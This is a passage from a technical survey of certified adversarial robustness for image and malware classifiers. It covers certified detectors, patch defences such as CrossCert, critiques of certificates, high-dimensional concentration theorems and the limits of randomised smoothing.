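These results pass Tramèr's test because the classifier they imply would not be a breakthrough. The detector's false alarm rate of 29.9% at ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 means that the implied classifier would be at most about 70% accurate at ε = 0.05. At that distance, the strongest attack in the paper changed the undefended network's answer on only 11.4% of pictures.

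Zhang and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the detector and looks for a wrong answer with as large a margin as possible. On CIFAR-10, both versions still caught every successful attack. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, the first version missed 12.6% of successful attacks and the second missed 1%. Because many attempts failed to change the answer, at most 2.8% of all attempts succeeded undetected against the first version and 0.9% against the second. But any miss within ε means that the method is not a certified detector by the paper's definition.

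The "certified" share also depended on the attack. For the first version on CIFAR-10, it was between 63% and 83% against the standard attack, depending on ε, and between 3% and 24% against the new one. A more thorough search raised it above 96%. A real certificate covers all attacks within its radius, so its coverage could not depend on which attack the researchers ran.

A different attack might do more damage. The detector depends entirely on its search, so an attacker could look for a misclassified input from which that search fails, for instance because the slopes are nearly flat or point the wrong way. A large margin makes the search harder, but it is only one way to defeat it. Flat slopes also made the neural networks in the PDF experiment look secure until Biggio and colleagues corrected their attack.

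### Can a detector guarantee that clean inputs pass?

A detector could instead guarantee that it never flags a clean input. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Certifiable Taboo Trap (CTT) certifies that clean inputs will pass but may miss attacks.

*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CTT, describes it differently. The paper claims guaranteed detection of adversarial perturbations of certain ℓ∞ sizes, under an assumption about the distribution of the data. It also reports small false-alarm rates on clean test data, which are hard to reconcile with a certificate that no clean input triggers an alarm.

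Proving that a detector catches every successful attack within ε requires knowing only the network and the norm, but proving that it accepts every clean input also requires specifying which inputs are clean, which a norm ball does not do. Usually, the best one can do is assume that future clean inputs come from the same distribution as past ones and bound how often the detector will wrongly reject them.

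### Stickers and other patches

A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. The usual threat model for such patch attacks lets the attacker rewrite everything inside one region of a given size, anywhere in the picture. Tramèr's reduction does not apply because patch size, unlike a distance, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Two successive changes in opposite corners can each fit in a small patch, but a single patch that covers both must be nearly as large as the picture.

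Certified detection is still possible with a set of masks chosen so that every possible patch lies entirely under at least one of them. The detector can protect a clean picture if the network gives it the same label with no mask and with each mask in turn. If an attacker adds a patch that changes the unmasked picture's label, the mask that covers the patch leaves the same pixels visible as it did on the clean picture, so the network still gives the original label under that mask. The detector raises a warning because the two labels disagree.

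The drawback is that a patch often triggers a warning even when the system could have recovered the correct label. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by running two defences that each try to recover the label. The first uses pairs of masks. If the network gives the same answer on the clean picture under every pair, no patch can change the recovered label. The second classifies many small pieces of the picture and takes a vote. If a patch can touch at most Δ pieces, it can move at most Δ votes from the winner to a rival, so a lead of more than 2Δ votes is safe. For example, with Δ = 2 and a vote of five to none, the worst patch leaves the winner ahead by three to two.

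In its basic form, CrossCert returns the first defence's answer and raises a warning when the two defences disagree. Suppose they agree on a clean picture and the second has a certificate for it. A patch may fool the first defence, but the second still gives the original label, so CrossCert raises a warning. If both have certificates, no patch can change the answer or cause a warning, which Zhou and colleagues call "unwavering" certification. Unlike the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues, this guarantee also stops an attacker who only wants to set off warnings.

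The full version of CrossCert can protect some pictures for which neither defence has a certificate. For each patch position, it lists the wrong labels that each defence might return without warning. If no pair of position and label appears on both lists, a single patch cannot make both defences return the same wrong label without warning, so CrossCert will detect any change to the answer.

With a vision transformer, the detector correctly classified up to 78.75% of CIFAR-10 pictures, 52.50% of CIFAR-100 pictures and 44.68% of ImageNet pictures with unwavering certification. This additional guarantee made the share of pictures with certified detection slightly lower than for ViP, the best earlier detector.

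### Can a certificate show that an input is clean?

A detector receives an input only after any tampering. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that researchers often overlook how this affects certificates. Papers tend to present a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This interpretation assumes that the input is clean and correctly labelled. Researchers know the true label in a test, but the operator of a deployed system does not. An altered input can also have a certificate, and its radius may then bound the distance back to the correct class.

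They call this the "paradox of detection without distinction" and illustrate it with a classifier that ignores its input and always assigns the same class a probability of 0.75. The smoothing formula then gives every input a certified radius of about 0.67σ, whether or not anyone has altered it.

They conclude that a certificate provides no information about whether an input has been attacked. This is true of tampering in general, but not of successful attacks. A certificate of radius r on a received input rules out any successful attack smaller than r, as the proof of Wong and Kolter's detection rule showed and Tramèr also observes. This holds even for the classifier that ignores its input, since no attack can change its answer.

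A certificate cannot rule out an attack larger than its certified radius. For example, suppose a scanner places files on a line, with malware above zero and harmless files below. An attacker moves a malware file from 0.3 to −0.5, where the answer "harmless" has a certified radius of 0.5. The certificate correctly proves that no alteration smaller than 0.5 changed the answer, but the attacker's alteration was 0.8. In general, a disguised file with certified radius r must have moved by at least r plus its original distance from the boundary, so an attacker who can make large enough changes can obtain a certificate.

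A certificate also does not rule out the other cases that Wong and Kolter's rule can miss, or a change outside the threat model, such as a rotation. How much reassurance it gives therefore depends on how well the operator knows what attackers can do. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer will not change if an attacker is known to stay within the certified distance.

They regard a missing certificate as the only reliable information an operator can act on. However, it is a weak signal of attack, because more than half of the clean pictures also lacked a certificate on SortNet at ε = 0.5.

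They also warn that certificates can help attackers, because a published radius shows where not to look for adversarial examples. They recommend giving certificates only to trusted users. This should help against attackers who can only query the system, but those who have the network's weights can often compute the radius themselves.

In response to the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none, the paper argues that the word "guarantee" encourages operators to neglect other protections, so certificates may provide "security theater" instead of security. The paper does not test this claim about behaviour on anyone who runs a certified classifier. Its more practical request is for context, because a certified radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know the typical distance between inputs. There might be many other clean inputs within that radius or none.

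## Why guarantees shrink in high-dimensional inputs

A certified radius of 2 can be generous for a small picture and tiny for a large one, because the large one has more input values. A handwritten digit has 784, while an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528. High dimension weakens guarantees through the geometry of the norms, the way some data fill the input space, and slack in particular proof methods. Of these, only the way the data fill the space can limit every classifier. A better proof can remove the slack, and the norm depends on the threat model researchers choose.

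### Converting a radius from one norm to another

An attacker who changes each of d input values by ε moves the input a Euclidean distance of ε√d. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r therefore has radius r/√d. The table gives conversions in both directions.

| Input | Number of values | Grey levels per value covered by an ℓ2 radius of 1 | ℓ2 radius needed to cover 8 grey levels per value |
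|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 9.1 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 4.6 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 0.66 | 12.2 |
| Malimg file | 262,144 | 0.50 | 16.1 |

On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1/388, which is less than one grey level. Stored photographs use whole grey levels, so this ℓ∞ ball contains no stored photograph except the original. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which converts to a third of a grey level per value, and 12% at a radius of 3, which converts to about two grey levels.

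Converting an ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ certificate does not weaken the original, which still covers large changes to a few pixels that a small ℓ∞ ball excludes. The ℓ2 certificate also gives an ℓ1 certificate of the same radius in any dimension, since the ℓ2 length of a change is never greater than its ℓ1 length.

### How the gradient spreads over the pixels

The feature-convex radius is the score divided by the product of the gradient's dual norm and the feature map's Lipschitz constant. Suppose two convex scores are equal at some input, and both gradients have Euclidean length 1. One score depends on a single coordinate there, and the other depends equally on all d coordinates, so each entry of its gradient has size 1/√d. The two ℓ2 radii are equal. Spreading the gradient over all the coordinates reduces its largest entry from 1 to 1/√d, which makes the ℓ1 radius √d times larger. It also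 raises the sum of the entries' sizes from 1 to √d, which makes the ℓ∞ radius √d times smaller. For d = 3,072, both factors are about 55. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, also prove a trade-off between robustness under different norms.

Pfrommer and colleagues expect the largest gradient entry to shrink as images grow, and the sum of the entries to grow in proportion to the image, which would reduce the ℓ∞ radius. But the faster the largest entry shrinks, the less the sum can grow, because the sum of d entries is at most d times the largest. If the largest entry shrinks in proportion to 1/d, the sum does not grow.

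For example, an image can be enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. If the new classifier averages each block before applying the old convex score, the new score is still convex because averaging is linear. Each entry of the old gradient appears b² times in the new one, at 1/b² of its old size. The ℓ1 radius therefore grows by a factor of b², the ℓ2 radius grows by a factor of b, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

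Enlarging a picture does not make it meaningfully harder to attack, since changing one original pixel now means changing b² copies of it. A larger ℓ1 radius for pictures may therefore reflect only this copying. Bytes in a malware file are not copies of one another, so a larger ℓ1 radius there does mean that the attacker must replace more bytes. The ℓ∞ radius can still be very small. If the gradient spreads evenly over all 262,144 inputs, an ℓ1 radius of 1,000 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, or about one step in a byte's value.

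### A 1% error close to half the class

Dimension can also limit the classifier itself. Suppose the sensitive class has a Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and a classifier misses 1% of it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality puts a lower limit on how fast a set grows when we add every point within a given distance. If a set A has probability Φ(a), then

$$P(\text{within } \eta\sigma \text{ of } A) \ge \Phi(a+\eta)$$

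where Φ is the normal distribution function from the smoothing formula. Let A be the set of missed inputs. Since 0.01 = Φ(−2.33), setting η = 2.33 makes the right-hand side Φ(0), or one half. At least half of the class therefore lies within 2.33σ of a missed input, whatever shape the missed region has.

This distance does not depend on the dimension, but typical distances from the class centre and between points grow with it. In two dimensions, a typical point lies about 1.2σ from the centre of the class, so 2.33σ is large by comparison. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical point lies about 55σ from the centre and 78σ from another typical point, so 2.33σ is comparatively small.

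| Share of the class missed | Half the class lies within | As a share of the typical distance to the centre, 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ | 5.6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 8.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 10.8% |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million makes the distance only about 2.6 times larger.

### Convex classifiers face the same limit

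A valid certificate at x with radius r means that no missed input lies closer than r. The isoperimetric inequality therefore limits certified accuracy on the sensitive class. If the classifier misses 1% of a Gaussian class, the share it can certify at radius r is at most

$$\Phi\left(2.33 - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is 91% at r = σ, 50% at 2.33σ and 25% at 3σ. The argument depends only on the probability of the missed region, so it also applies to an input-convex network, whose missed region is part of a convex set, and it would still apply with a perfect verifier.

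However, convexity does not make the limit worse. The affine score g(x) = 2.33σ − u·(x − m), where m is the centre of the class and u has length 1, misses exactly 1% of the class. Its gradient has length 1, so the tangent certificate has radius g(x), and the share certified at each radius equals the limit above, which no architecture can exceed on this class. A rounder harmless region would do worse. If it were a ball around m that contained 1% of the class in 3,072 dimensions, half the class would lie within about 1.64σ of it. The affine score is useful only if the harmless class lies far enough away in the direction u, which this calculation does not establish.

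### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this effect on data with a known shape. The two classes are the surfaces of spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

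A search along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. These were genuine errors because the search never left the sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, although some may have existed.

"Adversarial Spheres" studies classifiers that separate two concentric spheres in n dimensions. It proves that if a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. With 1% errors and n = 500, the estimated distance is about 0.10. This limit holds for every classifier that makes errors on the inner sphere, and the trained networks came close to it. It does not apply to a perfect classifier, which a network that squares its hidden units learned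 when it had unlimited training data. When the same kind of network was trained on a million points, at least 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect boundary requires, although its estimated error rate was far too low to measure by sampling.

Critics pointed out that the task is easy for the right model. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) notes that a linear model applied to the length of the input is robust, so the difficulty comes from the network structure. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method also gives a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

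A convex classifier can use the same shortcut. If the outer sphere is the sensitive class, the convex score ‖x‖₂ − 1.15 certifies every point on that sphere in any dimension at radius 0.15, half the gap between the spheres. If the inner sphere is the sensitive class, a designer can use ‖x‖₂, which has Lipschitz constant 1, as the feature, and the score 1.15 − ‖x‖₂ again certifies radius 0.15.

The absolute-value map from the earlier ring example also works well here. In 500 dimensions, the absolute coordinates of a random point add up to about 17.8 on the inner sphere and 23.2 on the outer one, with little variation. The score 20.5 − Σ|xᵢ| therefore separates nearly all the points and certifies a typical inner point at about 0.08. High dimension helps this classifier because the sum varies less relative to its average as the number of coordinates grows.

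### From spheres to independent bytes

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a version of the argument that does not require a sphere or a Gaussian. It applies to any concentrated distribution, meaning one where most of the distribution lies close to every set that contains at least half of it. Let α(b) be the largest share of the distribution that can lie further than b from such a set. If a classifier's error rate is above α(b), then more than half of the distribution lies within b of a misclassified input.

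More than half of the inputs must lie within b of an error. If at least half were further than b from every error, expanding that half by b would cover at least 1 − α(b) of all inputs. That is more than the share classified correctly, so the expansion would reach an error, which contradicts the assumption. Expanding the set of inputs that lie within b of an error then covers nearly all inputs.

The theorem limits every classifier whose error rate is high enough, if the inputs come from a concentrated distribution. One such case is a list of n independent features, with distance measured by the number of features changed. If S is the set of errors, the share of inputs within b changes of it satisfies

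$$P(\text{within } b \text{ changes of } S) \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{P(S)}$$

If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs with n features, half of all inputs lie within about 2.3√n feature changes of an error. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a similar result for yes-or-no features, in which an attacker who can change a number of features proportional to √n can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%.

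For a malware file of 262,144 bytes, 2.3√n is about 1,180 bytes, or 0.45% of the file. If the bytes were independent and a scanner missed 1% of malware, no method could certify more than half of the files against 1,180 replacements. Real programs have headers, instructions and repeated code, so their bytes are far from independent. The smoothing noise that Pfrommer and colleagues used on Malimg allows certificates of up to about 2,800 replaced bytes. If more than half of the files had valid certificates that large while the scanner missed 1% of them, the bytes could not be independent.

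*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that, for suitable distributions such as lists of independent features, an attacker can find a nearby error in polynomial time unless the error rate is negligible. In these cases, the computational difficulty of finding an error that is known to exist offers little protection.

### Data that fill a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images with values between 0 and 1, which lie in a cube. Their theorem concerns any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class relative to a uniform distribution. A random member of the class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label with probability at least

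$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1 and the probability is already 99.97% at ε = 1. With 3,072 values, the cube's diagonal has length 55, so ε = 1 is a small change.

Real classes do not fill the cube, so U can be enormous. Suppose members of a class use only half the range of each value. Their region then has volume 2⁻³⁰⁷², so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The theorem guarantees nothing for this class until ε reaches about 18.4, a third of the diagonal. It is valid for every classifier, but for real pictures it may guarantee only adversarial examples with large perturbations.

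The theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ changes, and Shafahi and colleagues note that this is not a flaw in their proof. For example, if a classifier checks only whether the first pixel is above ½, a random picture lies on average 0.25 from its boundary, in any dimension and in all three norms. This distance is tiny compared with the ℓ2 diagonal, but it is a quarter of the full range for an ℓ∞ change.

Allowing a classifier to answer "don't know", even on most of the cube, relaxes the theorem's limit on distance by at most a factor of two. This option would be useful for a malware scanner, since the attacker gains nothing if the scanner flags the altered file. Tramèr's reduction turns a detector, which can refuse to answer, into a classifier. If the detector is robust at distance ε, the classifier is robust at ε/2, so any theorem that limits all classifiers at ε/2 also limits all detectors at ε.

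### Pictures from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the assumption that images fill a cube. They assume instead that a generator, such as a neural network that makes pictures, turns a Gaussian vector z with k coordinates into an image. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, moving z by η moves the image by at most Lη. The Gaussian inequality applies to z, and the generator carries the result over to images. When no class has more than half of the probability, the share of images within distance η of a different label is at least

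$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

At η = 2L the share is above 80%. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as z, that length is about √k, where k is the dimension of the generator's input. A change of 2L is then small when L is much less than √k, so the relevant dimension is k rather than the number of pixels.

With a generator that had k = 100, the theorem predicted that a quarter of CIFAR-10 images would get a different label after a change of at most 10% of the image's length. The measured size of this change was 0.2% for an adversarially trained network and 0.02% for the same design with ordinary training. The theorem therefore allows a fifty-fold improvement over the adversarially trained network, though Fawzi and colleagues think that their bound is not tight. They also show that the generator need not be exact, because the limit on average robustness rises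 by only δ if the generator's images are within an average distance δ of real ones.

The theorem applies to people as well as networks, since a person who labels pictures is also a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people really do resist all small changes, then a smooth generator with a high-dimensional input cannot describe natural images. The theorem therefore tests the assumption that images come from such a generator as much as it limits classifiers.

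These theorems use different definitions of a successful change. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates results that rely on the classifier making ordinary test errors from those that apply even when it makes none.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | A successful change reaches | Classifiers limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on two spheres | A genuine error | All that make errors |
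| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | A genuine error | All with a high enough error rate |
| Shafahi and colleagues | No extreme peaks in density | Any other label | All, including perfect ones |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator | Any other label | All, including perfect ones |

If a change to any other label counts as an attack, the altered image may truly belong to the new class. Turning a 3 into an 8 with a few strokes would then count as an attack, even though the classifier labels both images correctly.

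### Do real images spread out enough?

The main reply to these theorems is that real images may lie near low-dimensional sets. Pal, Sulam and Vidal argued in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist when each class occupies a very small part of the input space. In the Gaussian example, suppose a class varies in only 10 directions, with standard deviation σ in each. Half of the class still lies within 2.33σ of a missed member, but a typical member is now only about 3σ from the centre, so 2.33σ is a large change.

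If a Gaussian class varies more in some directions than in others, the limit becomes 2.33 times the standard deviation in the most variable direction. Gilmer and colleagues applied this idea to MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors beyond a flat boundary, placed across one of the directions in which digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits, yet the average digit was 6.59 away from it in ℓ2 distance. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% errors, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. No known classifier has errors like the hypothetical ones, but the example rules out a general theorem that would explain the network's short distance by its error rate alone.

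An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues also suggests that robustness depends on the data rather than the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, as in the example above, and proved that the best achievable ℓ2 robustness grows in proportion to the picture's width. Ordinary training did not achieve this, and the networks for larger digits were easier to fool. With adversarial training, doubling the width roughly doubled the size of the changes that the network withstood. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, were far more vulnerable than those for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

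Low-dimensional data create a different problem, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell emphasise. If the training pictures lie near a thin surface, many directions lead off it, and the data provide little information about how to classify points there. A network can therefore classify every picture on the surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it. As a remedy, Fawzi and colleagues describe finding the closest picture that the generator can make and classifying that one instead. If every change that keeps the picture on the surface must exceed r to alter the label, then with this step any other change must be at least r/2 to alter it. The search for the closest picture can be slow, and the guarantee requires it to be exact.

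Another reply came from Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that classes in standard image data sets are further apart than the usual attacks can reach, so an accurate and robust classifier should exist. The cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 fit this argument, since every training cat is at least 0.94 in ℓ2 distance from every blend of training dogs. But in high dimension, the distance between samples can be much larger than the distance between the classes themselves. Random points on Gilmer's two spheres are about 1.64 apart, while the spheres are only 0.3 apart. Likewise, the gap between existing photographs of cats and dogs may be much wider than the gap between all possible cats and all possible dogs.

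Recent work has not settled the matter. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves a limit only for convolutional networks with random weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes concentration as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself. That seems right given the numbers above, since trained networks fail at distances far below the limits estimated for real pictures.

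### Why smoothing certifies small ℓ∞ radii

A randomised smoothing certificate uses only the share p of noisy copies that get the winning answer, so it must hold even for the worst base classifier with that share. With Gaussian noise, this is the classifier with a flat boundary used in the proof of the smoothing formula, and it loses its majority once the attacker's change reaches an ℓ2 length of σΦ⁻¹(p). Adding ε to each of d input values makes a change of ℓ2 length ε√d, so the loss from converting ℓ2 to ℓ∞ is unavoidable, and no certificate based on p alone can exceed an ℓ∞ radius of σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d.

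If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label and the allowed chance of error is 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is at most about 3.81. On ImageNet with σ = 1, the largest ℓ∞ radius is then 2.5 grey levels. Certifying 8 grey levels would require σ of at least 3.2, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.46 would be enough to certify 8 grey levels.

Other kinds of noise have the same problem. Suppose the noise in each of the d input values has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and is uncorrelated across values. The sum of the noise then has standard deviation σ√d, whatever the distribution. Consider a base classifier that gives the winning answer whenever the noise raises the sum of the inputs by less than 10σ√d. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, this happens at least 99% of the time.

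Now the attacker adds ε = 20σ/√d to every value, which raises the sum by 20σ√d. The classifier gives the original answer only if the noise lowers the sum by more than 10σ√d, which happens at most 1% of the time. For any noise of this kind, a winning share of 99% therefore cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius of 20σ/√d. The constant is worse than for Gaussian noise, but the factor √d is the same. Three papers from 2020, led by Greg Yang, Avrim Blum and Aounon Kumar, prove limits of this type for broad families of noise.

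These results limit what a certificate based only on vote share can prove. The smoothed classifier could withstand much larger changes, because the flat boundary that makes the certificate fail may look nothing like the boundary of the network in use. A certificate that uses more information about the network, such as its gradient or a Lipschitz constant, may be able to guarantee more. The relaxation barrier is similar in that it also limits one family of proofs.

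### Smoothing a smaller picture

Reducing the dimension before adding noise is one way around the limit. For example, averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 photograph gives a 32 × 32 picture, which is then smoothed. If the attacker changes every original value by at most ε, every average also changes by at most ε. The small picture has 3072 values, so its ℓ2 change is at most ε√3072. An ℓ2 radius of 1 in the small picture therefore covers changes of 4.6 grey levels per original value, compared with 0.66 at full resolution.

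This does not contradict the previous argument, because adding noise to an average is the same as adding identical noise to all 49 values in the block. The sum of that noise has a standard deviation seven times as large as it would if the noise in each value were independent. Averaging also removes detail. A classifier that sees only 32 × 32 averages cannot distinguish animals by the texture of their fur, and it would be less accurate on ImageNet's thousand classes.

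A network that withstands large independent noise must rely on something similar even on the full photograph. At σ = 3.2, the noise in a 7 × 7 average has standard deviation 0.46, the level required for a guarantee of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. That much noise can leave broad shapes visible but hides most fine detail. Delattre and Cao describe a method that removes some of the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy pictures, before an ordinary classifier labels the result. They credit it with the best certified results on ImageNet. The method raises the winning share p, which makes larger noise usable, but the factor √d remains.

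*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for sampling. It trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean picture, then subtracts a safety margin measured on separate data. On the paper's image benchmarks, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, and the computation saved made up for the training after about 100,000 pictures. The radius still comes from σΦ⁻¹(p), so the ℓ∞ limit is unchanged.

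The safety margin also adds the assumption that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. An attacker, however, might look for an input on which the second network overestimates p. Ordinary sampling avoids this weakness because it draws fresh noise for each input.

Lipschitz certificates can also weaken as inputs grow. Delattre and Cao note that standard self-attention, the operation in which a transformer compares all parts of its input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. A modified version has one, but the known bound grows in proportion to N log N for an input of N parts, so with thousands of parts the certified radius is too small to be useful. This limit again comes from the available proof, and a tighter bound or a different form of attention could remove it.
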